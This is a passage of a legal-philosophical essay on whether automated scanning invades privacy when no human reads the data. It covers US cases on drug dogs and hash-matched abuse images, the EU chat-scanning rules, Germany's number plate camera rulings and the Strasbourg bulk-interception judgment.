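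Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. The lawyer Vivian Wen explains that the complaint listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" gleaned, but did not identify "what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used". Wise also refused to consider an order against future use, because the plaintiffs could switch the feature off.

Her ruling is compatible with Koh's in Matera's case. Matera had alleged that Google's software scanned his messages, while the Gemini plaintiffs described only what the software could do. Wise faulted them for failing to say what Gemini had accessed, but did not require them to show that an employee had read it. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reports that she allowed them to amend their complaint. However, the evidence they would need about particular messages may exist only in Google's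 records.

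## Sniffer dogs and scanners that match known abuse images

Posner's argument applies only until an officer reads a flagged message. A line of American drug cases supports a broader argument that also covers flagged items. Under this argument, if a test can reveal only one fact, and nobody has a right to hide that fact, the test reveals nothing private about innocent people and only what guilty people had no right to hide. Internet companies run a roughly similar test when they check their users' files against lists of known child abuse images.

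### Place, Jacobsen and Caballes

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution prohibits unreasonable government searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search private belongings. In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents had a trained dog smell a traveller's luggage. The Supreme Court held that the agents had kept the luggage too long, but that the sniff was not a search. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later explained in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that the dog could smell the luggage without anyone opening it and could indicate only whether contraband was present.

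*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) extended this reasoning to a chemical test. FedEx employees had opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose agent tested a trace of the powder for cocaine. As the Second Circuit recounted in *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed this without a warrant because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, which Congress had decided nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing privately. From a negative result, the agent would not have learned even whether the powder was sugar or talcum powder.

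In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), one state trooper wrote Roy Caballes a warning for speeding while another walked a dog around his car. The dog alerted at the boot, where the troopers found marijuana. The Supreme Court upheld the sniff, reasoning that official conduct that reveals only contraband "compromises no legitimate privacy interest". The Fourth Circuit quotes those words in *United States v. Lowers* (2026).

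When an agent discovers a smuggler's cocaine, the smuggler loses privacy on the access account, because someone now knows what he was hiding. Because of the word "legitimate", the Court's reasoning implies only that this loss does not violate his rights. The argument leads to a stronger claim about a traveller with nothing illegal in her bag, which is that she has hardly lost any privacy.

The argument also depends on who or what carries out the test. If a customs officer unpacked the traveller's suitcase and told the police only "yes" or "no", the police would learn as little as they do from a dog, but the officer would have seen her clothes and letters. The dog can smell everything in the suitcase without learning anything private about her. To that extent the argument still relies on Posner's view that only some observers can invade privacy.

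Justice David Souter dissented in *Caballes* because dogs make mistakes. He wrote that the infallible dog "is a creature of legal fiction", and cited a study in which dogs in artificial tests gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time. After a false alert, police open the boot and see any private things inside. Souter therefore regarded the sniff as a limited search that officers use to justify a fuller one.

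Even a fairly good dog can send officers mostly to innocent people. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 cars carry drugs, and a dog alerts to nine of them and to one in ten of the other 990. Police would open 108 cars and find no drugs in 99 of them. The sniff itself may have revealed nothing private about those 99 drivers, but they lose privacy when an officer searches their belongings because of the alert.

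### How software matches files

In *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit describes how trained reviewers at Google look at a file, decide whether it shows child sexual abuse and assign it a standard category. An algorithm then reduces the file to a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and Google adds the hash to a list. When a user uploads a file, software computes its hash and compares it with the list. If the hash matches one on the list, Google reports the file to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes it to the police. Google sometimes reports a file without an employee looking at it first.

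American law does not require companies to search for child sexual abuse material, but they must report it once they know of it. Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Johnson* (2026).

Exact matching misses a known image if someone has cropped it or saved it in another format, because any change to a file produces a different hash. The hash in Brillhart's case was apparently an MD5 hash, which has 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, so two different files will almost never share one by chance. Courts have cited very different figures for the accuracy of exact matching. One accepted that files with the same hash have a 99.99 per cent probability of being identical, while another quoted a state agency's manual that put the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808. Neither figure measures the error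 rate of any company's system.

Exact matching also repeats any mistake by the person who labelled the original. The Fourth Circuit cites a 2024 case in which Facebook reported two images as matches to material that did not meet the federal definition of child sexual abuse material, and an FBI agent opened them without a warrant.

Other systems tolerate small changes to a picture. They typically compute a code from visual features, such as shapes and colours, so that similar pictures get similar codes. They report a match when two codes are close enough. This catches resized or edited copies, but it can also flag a different picture that looks similar. Loosening the threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

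Google's video tool, CSAI Match, flags a video if any part of it matches part of a known abuse video. According to the D.C. Circuit, the tool flags slightly modified copies and videos that mix known abuse footage with harmless material. An officer who opens a long video because a few seconds of it matched may therefore watch private footage that no reviewer has seen.

When a scan for exact matches finds none, the file's owner loses almost no privacy. Nobody can reconstruct a photograph from its hash, and the hash identifies the photograph only to someone who already has a copy or a record of its hash. On the access account, her privacy is intact. She had already given the file to the provider, so the comparison takes away little further control. Unlike an advertising scan that builds a profile, it need not leave any record about her.

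### What a match reveals when nobody opened the file

*Jacobsen* also established that police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they learn nothing significant that the private party had not already learned. If a Google employee opens a user's file and sees abuse, a detective may look at it too without a warrant. Federal appeals courts, which cover different regions called circuits, have had to decide whether this rule also applies when only software has examined the file.

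In *Ackerman*, AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and looked at all four. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent, and that the analyst had conducted a search, because the email and the three unmatched images could have contained anything. It did not decide whether opening only the matched image would have been a search. Neil Gorsuch, the future Supreme Court justice who wrote the opinion, also suggested that the cocaine test in *Jacobsen* might now count as a search, because the Supreme Court had held in 2012 that the government can conduct a search by physically intruding on someone's property to get information, even if the person's expectation of privacy is not at issue.

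The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. William Miller* (2020) that a detective needed no warrant to open two images in Miller's Gmail account that Google's software had matched to known abuse images. The court reached this conclusion because it was virtually certain that the detective would see nothing beyond what a Google reviewer had already seen in identical files. According to vLex's text of *United States v. Miller*, Miller had not disputed that the matching was almost perfectly accurate. In its *United States v. Miller*, EPIC objects that neither Google nor the government had disclosed the matching algorithm.

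A year later, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). An officer had viewed Wilson's email attachments, which nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened. The court held that the officer needed a warrant, reversed the decision to admit the evidence and vacated the conviction. By viewing the pictures, the officer had learned details that Google's report did not describe. Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy* quotes Wilson's lawyer as saying that a picture conveys far more than a hash match.

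In *Maher*, the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth and explained that looking at a picture, unlike testing a powder, tells an officer more than "yes" or "no". He sees how many children are in the picture and roughly how old they are or, if the match is wrong, somebody's unrelated and possibly embarrassing private image. The court thought that a match could well justify a warrant but could not replace one. It upheld Maher's conviction because the police had reasonable grounds at the time to believe that they did not need a warrant.

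Courts disagree partly about what a hash is. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), the recipient of a misdirected shipment of films read the labels on the boxes but could not make out the films themselves. The Supreme Court held that FBI agents needed a warrant to watch them with a projector. Courts that require a warrant for matched files compare the hash to those labels. In *Brillhart*, the Eleventh Circuit sided with the Sixth, replying that a computer calculates the hash from the same ones and zeros that make up the picture, so the hash "is the content".

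The Eleventh Circuit is right that a hash is more than an attached label, but calling it the content goes too far, because nobody can tell from a hash what the picture shows. A match identifies a picture without describing it, much as a catalogue number identifies a book. In Maher's case Google had apparently not kept the original picture, so nobody could look up what the hash referred to.

Courts also disagree about whether it matters whose file the reviewer saw. The courts in *Maher* and *Lowers* held that a reviewer who looks at a stranger's file cannot reduce the suspect's privacy in his own. The Eleventh Circuit answered that the match shows the same file is in the suspect's account.

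The access account partly supports both sides. The reviewer who saw the original picture learned nothing about Maher. But the most damaging private fact about him was that he had the picture, and the police learned that from Google's report before anyone opened his file. Unless Maher himself appeared in the picture, most of what the investigator learned by looking at it was about the child.

Some of the disagreement comes from the evidence in each case. In *Brillhart*, witnesses testified without contradiction that two files with the same hash are the same file. In *Lowers*, a Google employee said in an affidavit that the system finds "exact or very similar" images, and the government offered no evidence of the system's accuracy. At the hearing, the government's lawyer quoted odds of 1 in 9.2 quintillion, then admitted that no expert in the case had supplied the figure.

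As of the end of July 2026, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits allowed police to open an exactly matched file without a warrant, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth required one. In *Johnson*, the D.C. Circuit noted that CSAI Match might have flagged altered or partial copies. The court knew of no court that had held that an inexact match was enough, and it left the question open.

Lowers and Johnson lost their appeals anyway, for reasons that did not depend on what a match reveals. But the rule can decide a case. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025), a federal trial court found that officers should have had a warrant and did not accept good faith as an excuse.

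### The European Union's rules on scanning messages

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies, so these rulings concern what police may do after a match. EU law also protects the confidentiality of messages against the companies that carry them, so a provider needs a legal exception to scan them.

Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the EU adopted a new temporary exception in July 2026, after an earlier one had lapsed. The new regulation is valid until 3 April 2028 and lets providers choose to look for child sexual abuse material, except in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026) lists Outlook, Gmail and Instagram among the services that can use the exception.

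In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have extended scanning to encrypted messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports that negotiators have provisionally removed encrypted messages from the proposal. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, writes in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* that talks in late September ended without a deal on mass scanning.

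In November at least nine governments wanted to let providers look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them sexually. Other governments would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. The European Parliament also wants to limit searches to known material, and to require that searches target specific users and be approved in advance. Negotiators scheduled their next meeting for 8 December 2026. If they do not agree, the temporary rules will stay in force until they expire.

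### When one of the conditions fails

The single-fact argument depends on a low error rate, a fixed list and a category that nobody has a right to hide. A search for known abuse images comes closest to meeting all three conditions. A search for new images has no list to check against, so software has to estimate what each picture shows. It might flag a photograph of a child's rash that a parent took for a doctor, and someone would have to look at the photograph to tell that it wasn't abuse. In a search for grooming, software has to interpret conversations, and most of the messages it examines are legal to send. The result is a suspicion about a relationship that the people involved may have every right to keep private.

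As with the filtering of intercepted messages, even a very low error rate can affect many people when a provider scans enough files. The owner of a wrongly flagged file loses privacy when an employee or officer opens it. Requiring a warrant would not reliably prevent this, because the judge would usually have little evidence except the same mistaken match.

Users also have to trust whoever controls the list, because they cannot tell from the hashes which pictures or documents it covers. If a government made a provider add a banned pamphlet, the same software could identify everyone who had stored an identical copy, and users would notice no change. Apple delayed a plan to scan users' images after privacy advocates raised a similar worry, according to Bloomberg Law. A provider that kept the hashes of every upload could also check old uploads against items added to the list years later.

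A change in the law can also change what people are entitled to keep private. After Colorado legalised small amounts of marijuana for adults, police there still had dogs that could detect both marijuana and illegal drugs but could not show which they had smelled. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that a sniff by such a dog is a search under Colorado's constitution, because the dog might be alerting to something a person was allowed to have.

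## German number plate cameras and data deleted within seconds

German police check passing cars much as internet companies check files. A roadside camera photographs a car, and software reads the number plate and compares it with a list of plates the police are looking for. The system reports any match and otherwise deletes the plate and the picture within seconds. An email provider still has a user's file after a scan finds nothing, and an intelligence agency may keep an unmatched message for months, but the German police have no data left to read. If the check still affects a driver whose plate didn't match in a way that needs justifying, the reason can't be that someone read her data or might read it later.

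The Federal Constitutional Court, Germany's highest court on constitutional questions, held in 2008 that the check does not interfere with the rights of a driver whose plate matches nothing. In December 2018 it decided by five votes to two that the check does interfere with that driver's rights.

### Informational self-determination

Both rulings concern the right to informational self-determination, roughly a person's right to decide who may collect and use data about her. In a 1983 judgment on a national census, the court derived this right from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of the personality.

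The right resembles the control account, but it covers more than private information. A number plate is on public display, like the glasses in Macnish's example. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) holds that the right still covers plates, because police can use a plate to look up the owner and the camera system also records the place, date, time and direction of travel. Computers can store such details indefinitely and combine them with other data, so the judges concluded that in modern data processing "there simply is no insignificant personal data".

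German judges first ask whether the state has interfered with the right. If it has, they ask whether the interference is justified, which requires a clear enough statute and a purpose important enough to justify the burden on people. An interference that meets these requirements does not violate the right. An interference also need not be a privacy loss in the sense of the access account.

### The 2008 ruling on non-matches

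In the 2008 case, car owners challenged police laws in two German states, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008) says there is no interference only if police make the comparison promptly and find no match. The law and the technology must also ensure that the data stays anonymous and that the system deletes it immediately and without trace, so that nobody can connect it to a person.

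The judges reasoned that data deleted in this way does not endanger the driver. They thought the danger begins when the system stores a plate number, because officials can then evaluate it and act on it. Like Posner, they saw no intrusion when a machine sorts data and finds nothing, but unlike him, they based this conclusion on the data being deleted.

The court struck down both laws anyway, because they did not specify the purposes for which police could check plates. They were so vague that police might have used the cameras to follow particular cars and piece together their owners' movements. In *Kennzeichenfahndung vorerst gestoppt*, the civil liberties association Humanistische Union welcomed much of the judgment but criticised the exception for non-matches.

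### Why the court changed its mind

The 2018 order came from a complaint by a car owner with homes in Bavaria and Austria, who often drove on Bavarian motorways and did not want the police to scan his plate. Bavaria's highest administrative court ruled that a scan without a match did not interfere with his rights, but that the risk of a false match did, though justifiably. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed, ruling that even a false match would not interfere with his rights (Landesanwaltschaft Bayern, 2014). The federal judges thought that an officer who looks at a misread plate is only correcting the machine's mistake. They also ruled out a true match, since the man's plate was on no police list, and therefore never examined whether the Bavarian law was constitutional.

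The constitutional judges held that recording a plate, comparing it with a list and using a match can each be an interference. They kept an exception from earlier cases for data that a system picks up without targeting it and for purely technical reasons, if the system deletes the data immediately, anonymously and without trace, and the authorities have no interest in it. An example might be a receiver that briefly picks up a neighbouring channel while tuning to the right one.

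To distinguish such accidents from interferences, the judges considered the purpose of the surveillance and the intended use of the data, and asked whether the authorities' interest in the data had "already taken such specific shape" that the people concerned were directly affected. The Federal Constitutional Court had stated this test in its 2008 judgment, but there it considered what was left after the comparison. In 2018 it applied the test to what the police wanted before the comparison took place.

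The police don't know which passing cars are on their list until they compare the plates, so they are interested in every plate. The judges therefore held that recording unmatched plates is "a necessary and intended part" of the search, not a by-product, because the police could not find a wanted car without checking the others. In the judges' view, automating the check does not make it less deliberate, and it lets the police check far more people than officers could without it.

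The court then addressed the objection that a driver suffers no inconvenience if her plate produces no match. It replied that she may continue her journey unhindered only if the police records contain nothing relevant about her. It found harm in the check itself as well as in its consequences, because people in a free society may move about without the state arbitrarily registering their movements and without having to prove that they obey the law.

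Bavaria's cameras also differ from ordinary speed cameras, which measure every car but photograph only those going too fast, so no other driver's personal data enters the system. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2019), examined a harder case in light of the order, average-speed cameras. They must recognise each car at two points to work out its speed, so they record law-abiding drivers too. But the judges had also justified treating traffic enforcement more leniently because it targets a risky activity.

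The judges' argument shows that the police deliberately do something to every driver, but not that they learn anything about her. On the access account, a driver whose plate doesn't match the list has lost no privacy, and Menges would agree. Munch's inquiry account fits the order much better, because comparing a plate with a list is a step in finding out whether the car is wanted, and the police take that step with every car.

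A number plate camera can interfere with a driver's right even if nobody sees her plate, and a later ruling makes it clearer that German courts do not treat human perception as decisive. *Fundstellensammlung Polizeirecht*, a case digest by Arzt, Beger and colleagues (2026), summarises a 2023 decision from Lüneburg about officers who secretly watched a place without technical aids. The officers did not interfere with a person's right if they occasionally noticed her and she had nothing to do with the purpose of the operation. Their observation became an interference once it concerned that purpose and turned into targeted data collection.

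### Less weight, but still an interference

The judges wrote that the weight of the interference is "significantly lessened" because the comparison takes seconds and the system deletes an unmatched plate at once, before anyone learns of it. They also counted in the state's favour that plates are openly visible and identify a person only indirectly, and that most drivers face no negative consequences.

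The judges considered the interference more serious because the police secretly check an indefinite number of people who have given them no reason to, and because serial checks in public places can make people feel watched. Drivers whose plates produce no match never find out they were checked. The judges wrote that this spares them inconvenience but does not make the interference less serious, because the measure still impairs their freedom. Overall, they found an interference "of considerable weight".

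This weight determined what the police may do. They can use the cameras to protect life, liberty and the security of the state, but also somewhat lesser interests, such as valuable property, that would not justify the most intrusive kinds of surveillance. They do not have to notify the drivers they check. Fast deletion therefore gives the police more freedom than a lasting record would, but they still need a law and a good reason. The European Court of Human Rights also treats some interferences as more serious than others in its rulings on bulk interception.

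This approach avoids a difficulty in the debate about Posner, in which both sides tend to treat machine processing as either harmless or equivalent to reading. A judge who can call an interference real but light can require a legal basis for it without exaggerating what happened to a driver whose plate matched nothing. But "interference" then covers very different things, from a plate held in a computer for a second to a recording of someone's bedroom. A finding of interference means that the state has to justify itself, but it is of little use for judging how much privacy anyone has lost.

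### Officers and false matches

Police officers see some innocent drivers' plates because the software sometimes misreads a plate as one on the list. When the system reports a match, an officer compares the photograph on his screen with the listed plate and deletes the record by hand if they differ.

False matches were common. According to the Federal Administrative Court (2014), cameras in Bavaria scanned about 8 million plates a month from June to September 2011 and reported 40,000 to 50,000 matches, of which only 500 to 600 were true. Nearly 99 in 100 reported matches were therefore false. The journal FIfF-Kommunikation (2017), published by an association of German computer professionals, attributed the false matches to reading errors.

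The system was slightly larger when the order appeared in February 2019. The Bavarian government (Bayerische Staatsregierung) counted 22 fixed installations at 15 sites, which about 8.5 million vehicles passed each month. Police followed up about 10,000 times a year, or about once for every 10,000 scans, usually by pursuing and stopping the car. The complainants' supporters put the share of false reports at 98 per cent in Humanistische Union's *Bundesverfassungsgerichtsurteil zur Kfz-Kennzeichenkontrolle*.

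On the access account, only these drivers, whose plates were misread, could have lost any privacy to the police, and they lost very little. The officer sees a plate that any bystander could have seen, and he does not learn the owner's name unless he looks it up. He does learn where the car was and when, which could matter if he recognised it. The constitutional judges did not need to decide how serious this loss was, because they reasoned that the interference had already occurred when the camera recorded the plate.

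### Which parts of the Bavarian law fell

The court did not forbid number plate checks, and most of Bavaria's rules survived. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition pursuant to the Bavarian Police Act* (2019) explains that Bavaria had no power to authorise checks aimed at illegal border crossings, because border protection is a federal matter. That part was void. The judges declared four other parts incompatible with the constitution:

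- Police could use the cameras to avert any danger, however minor, when the weight of the interference called for an important interest.
- They could make random checks on transit routes anywhere in Bavaria to combat cross-border crime and illegal residence. The judges accepted such checks within 30 kilometres of the border, as compensation for the border controls that EU countries had abolished, but found no clear link to the border further inland.
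- They did not have to record why they had ordered a check. Since drivers rarely learn of one, data protection officials and courts would have had little to review.
- They could use a match for purposes unrelated to the original check, even if those purposes were not important enough to justify a check of their own.

These four parts remained in force until Bavaria replaced them, or until the end of 2019 at the latest. The judges also read the law narrowly, so that police may compare plates only with records relevant to the reason for the check. Police therefore cannot set up cameras to counter one danger and use them to search for every wanted person.

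The defects concerned when and where police could start a check, which list they could check against, and what they could do with the results. None concerned how the system handled unmatched plates. By six votes to one, the judges also held that police generally need specific grounds for such a search and may not check people at any time and place on pure speculation.

### Disagreement over the reversal

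*Zwischen modernem Sicherheitsrecht und klassischem Polizeirecht* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) observes that after the reversal, number plate checks appear considerably more intrusive than in the 2008 judgment, but the consequences change little. This point has some merit, because the court had already demanded a clear purpose and firm limits in 2008, when it thought that only some drivers suffered an interference.

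The change was decisive, though, for the man who brought the Bavarian case, because the Federal Administrative Court had found no interference and so had not examined the law. Once every scan counted as an interference, a driver whose plate was on no list could have the whole law reviewed. Alexander Roßnagel, a law professor quoted in Forum Privatheit's *Automatisierte Kfz-Kennzeichenkontrollen verfassungsmäßig* (2019), welcomed the order because it confined the checks to particular occasions and serious dangers.

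The detectives' union BDK objected to the court's limits on the police. It argued that society as a whole bears the consequences of such limits, for example if police cannot identify a culprit, and that nobody should then blame the police. This argument is about what can justify an interference, so someone could accept it completely and still agree with the court that the police interfere with every driver's right.

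### From number plates to data analysis and faces

In 2023 the court applied the same approach to software that searches data the police already hold. Hesse had bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir in 2017 and connected it to several police databases. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to the system, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar searches but had not yet used it.

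The judges held that such analysis interferes with the informational self-determination of everyone whose personal data it uses. Citing the 2018 order, they accepted that the interference is less severe if the software finishes a comparison in seconds and the police take no action when there is no match. The additional burden is minor when police run a simple cross-check on small amounts of data from narrowly defined sources.

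The intrusion on privacy is much more serious when the software looks for statistical patterns without a specific search term, or assesses how dangerous a person is. Unlike a plate check, which compares a plate with a list that people have drawn up, this kind of analysis can produce suspicions and personality profiles that nobody had before. The judges were especially wary of self-learning systems, because officials may be unable to check their results. They declared Hamburg's power to analyze data for the prevention of future crimes void and Hesse's unconstitutional in its existing form, because neither law set a high enough threshold for using it.

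Lower courts have drawn similar conclusions. In a 2023 decision listed by Arzt and colleagues, a court in Trier held that a camera system for catching drivers who use their phones interferes with informational self-determination and needs a legal basis, even during a trial run, at least if drivers are fined as a result. In 2024 Saxony's constitutional court held that police there could not rely on a general clause in their police law for automated data analysis.

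The next dispute is about facial recognition, on which the Federal Constitutional Court has not yet ruled, according to *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector*. The paper treats the number plate order as a guide. In that order, the judges counted it in the plate cameras' favour that the cameras did not target highly personal features such as a face. If cameras did target faces, quick deletion would have to make up for a greater intrusion.

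A pending case in Frankfurt may test this. In April 2026 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, filed its arguments against biometric video surveillance in the city. Its *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026) contends that the factors that might mitigate the interference carry no substantial weight. It also objects that the law sets no binding minimum for how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

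## Bulk interception before the European Court of Human Rights

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has filtered internet traffic much as German police filter passing cars, but it captured private messages and kept some of the data for months. Bulk interception means capturing the communications of very many people, most of whom are under no suspicion, and filtering them later. After Snowden's disclosures, journalists and human rights organisations challenged the practice before the European Court of Human Rights in three joined cases, known as *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The court sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints that states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Its 17-judge Grand Chamber gave the final judgment on 25 May 2021.

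Article 8 of the Convention protects everyone's right to "respect for his private and family life, his home and his correspondence". The two sides disagreed about when GCHQ had meaningfully interfered with that right.

### How GCHQ filtered the traffic

Most of what the public knows about the filtering comes from a report by the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015). Most internet traffic travels through fibre-optic cables. Each cable carries several "bearers", which GCHQ compared to television channels. There are about 100,000 bearers worldwide. GCHQ tapped a small share of them, chosen for their likely intelligence value, and ran two filtering systems.

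The first system compared all traffic on the tapped bearers with a list of selectors, identifiers of known targets such as email addresses. It collected every message that matched and discarded the rest. Analysts then chose which collected messages to read and never looked at the vast majority.

The second system helped GCHQ find previously unknown threats and covered only some of the tapped bearers. Software first discarded the traffic least likely to be useful. It then ran complex queries, which might combine three or four criteria, and listed the results in an index. Analysts could open only items in the index, and used the information shown there to decide which to open.

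During the Strasbourg case, the British government disclosed roughly how long GCHQ kept the data:

| Data | How long GCHQ kept it |
|---|---|
| Messages checked only against selectors, with no match | Discarded immediately |
| Messages also checked with complex queries, but not selected | A few days |
| Messages selected for examination | Normally no more than a few months |
| Communications data, such as who contacted whom and when | Up to several months, even without a match |

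If the woman's email to her brother about her medical test had passed through this system, GCHQ would have deleted the text within days but could have kept a searchable record for months showing that she had written to him.

According to the committee's report, thousands of billions of communications cross the internet every day, but the published version blacks out most of the figures for GCHQ. It gives the number of communications analysts read only as an unspecified number of thousands a day, which could mean 2,000 or 200,000. The figures also exclude messages that GCHQ received from its American partners. Just Security cites an estimate by former agency staff that 95 per cent of the signals intelligence handled at GCHQ was American.

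The committee was surprised to find that bulk interception was valuable to GCHQ mainly for the information associated with messages, such as who sent them and when, rather than for their content.

### What the two sides argued

The British government argued that a meaningful interference occurred only when GCHQ selected a message for examination or an analyst examined it. It said that if GCHQ discarded a message almost at once, or held it for a few days in an "amorphous soup" of data, the effect on anyone's rights was minimal at most.

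This resembles Posner's position, but the government counted a message as selected once it was in the index, even if no analyst ever opened it. On the access account, an index entry takes away someone's privacy only if an analyst learns something about her from it. The government therefore counted some cases in which an analyst could easily have read a message but did not.

The applicants argued that GCHQ's interception, storage, automated processing and examination of a message were each a separate interference with privacy. They compared the stored data to a "well organised and indexed library" in which officials could quickly find whatever they wanted. Clapper had used a library to make the opposite point, that officials leave most of the books on the shelves. The applicants added that, as machine learning improved, storage and automated processing could be highly intrusive even if nobody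 viewed the underlying data.

One of the applicants, the campaign group Liberty, had already told the parliamentary committee that interception by machines infringes privacy. When committee members asked whether proof that bulk interception had prevented terrorist attacks would change their minds, Liberty's witness and another campaigner said no. The committee replied that the agencies could not discover unknown threats without bulk interception. Like the German detectives' union, the committee was arguing about what can justify an interference and did not address when one begins.

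### The four stages

The judges described bulk interception as "a gradual process" and divided it into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and the data about them, and keeps them initially.
2. It applies selectors and queries to them, mostly automatically.
3. Analysts examine the selected material for the first time.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, for example in a report or by sharing them with another country.

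The Court held that Article 8 applies at every stage of bulk interception and that the degree of interference increases from one stage to the next. Interception followed by the immediate discarding of some communications "does not constitute a particularly significant interference". The need for safeguards is greatest when someone analyzes information about a particular person or an analyst examines the content of messages.

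The German constitutional judges had also recognised an interference when a computer checks data and finds nothing. They gave it considerable weight even though the system deleted the data within seconds, whereas the Strasbourg judges thought the first stage of bulk interception less serious.

### The rule that storage is enough

The Strasbourg judges relied on an older rule that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference. They traced it to *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), in which a man lost a job at a naval museum because of information in a secret police register. The police had stored and released the information, and the authorities had refused to let him respond to it. The court found that these acts together were an interference, so the case did not show that storage alone would have been enough.

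The court went further in *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000). The Swiss authorities had intercepted a call to a businessman from the Soviet embassy in Bern, and an official had then filled in a card about him. The government argued that the card had caused him no inconvenience, but the court held that storing it was an interference, whether or not anyone used it later.

In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), police had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people who had not been convicted. The court held that keeping the DNA profiles interfered with their private lives, even though a profile is a code that only a few people can interpret, and only with a computer. Under Macnish's understanding condition, by contrast, the two people would lose privacy only to someone who could understand what the profiles meant.

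In both *Leander* and *Amann*, the court held that storing information about a person's private life interferes with their Article 8 rights. Officials had compiled the entries in those cases, so someone knew what was in them. In *Big Brother Watch*, the court applied the same rule to messages that only software had handled.

### What the court required and what it allowed

Because the interference grows from stage to stage, the judges required "end-to-end safeguards". A state must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. It must also meet more specific requirements:

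- A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, though it need not be a court.
- The authorisation must identify at least the categories of selectors that the agency will use.
- Before using a selector linked to an identifiable person, the agency must justify it in writing and obtain internal approval.
- An independent authority must supervise every stage, and anyone who suspects interception must have an effective remedy, even if the state never notifies them.

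British law failed the first three because a government minister authorised the interception, the warrants did not cover categories of selectors, and analysts could add a selector for a named person without prior approval. The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8. They also found that the law gave too little protection to journalists' confidential material, and that the separate rules for obtaining communications data from phone and internet companies were unlawful.

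All three failures concerned decisions officials made before any analyst opened a message. If an interference began only when someone read a message, it would be much harder to explain why an independent body must approve the tapping of cables.

But the court did not forbid bulk interception. It accepted that the practice is of "vital importance" for identifying threats to national security, and did not require agencies to have reasonable suspicion of the people whose messages they intercept. It also upheld the British rules on receiving intelligence from foreign agencies, by twelve votes to five. The UK Human Rights Blog's *UK’s Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (2021) therefore warns against treating the judgment as a simple victory for privacy groups.

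The judges were also not persuaded that collecting communications data in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. Software can use this data to map a person's contacts, movements and browsing, even if the messages are encrypted or reveal little.

### Critics who think the early stages count for too little

Three of the judges, Paul Lemmens, Faris Vehabović and Marko Bošnjak, agreed that Britain had violated Article 8 but thought the first stage was already a significant interference. They argued that interception puts people's messages in the hands of the state, that every later stage depends on it, and that people who suspect it may change their behaviour.

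The first of these reasons is the strongest, at least for anyone who understands privacy as effective choice. The second does not show that the first stage is serious in itself, since a necessary first step can be much less serious than what follows. The third concerns a chilling effect, which depends on what people believe about the state.

The three judges also pointed out that the court had no information about how GCHQ decided what to discard. A fourth judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, complained that the majority had made "educated guesses" about the degree of interference at each stage without knowing how many selectors or bearers GCHQ used. This is a fair criticism of the majority's ranking, but it doesn't help show whether the interference at the early stages is serious or trivial.

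In the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand*, the legal scholar Nora Ni Loideain objects that the Grand Chamber departed from earlier rulings without explanation. Those rulings had treated access to intercepted data as a separate and further interference, while the Grand Chamber treated interception and access as a single process in which the interference grows more intense. The requirement to assess necessity at each stage answers part of her objection. But the court also makes a "global assessment" of the whole system, so a state might compensate for a weak safeguard at one stage with a strong one at another.

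Zalnieriute (2022), in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, criticises the court for focusing on procedure and not asking whether bulk interception works or is proportionate. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) agrees with those who called the judgment and a parallel one about Sweden the "grand normalization of mass surveillance". These criticisms, too, mainly concern justification, not how serious a brief capture is.

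### Critics who think the court counts harmless steps

The opposite criticism, which follows from the British government's argument, is that "interference" may seem too strong a word when software deletes its copy of a message a moment after making it and nobody can ever read that copy. According to The Independent, members of the parliamentary committee insisted in 2015 that bulk interception did not amount to mass intrusion on the privacy of British citizens.

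The French and Dutch governments, which intervened in the case, added that bulk interception is not necessarily more intrusive than targeted interception, because officials who tap one suspect's phone are likely to examine nearly everything they record, but examine only a small part of what they intercept in bulk. This is a good point about any one person, but bulk interception affects far more people. The court offered no way to weigh a slight interference with millions against a severe one with a single suspect.

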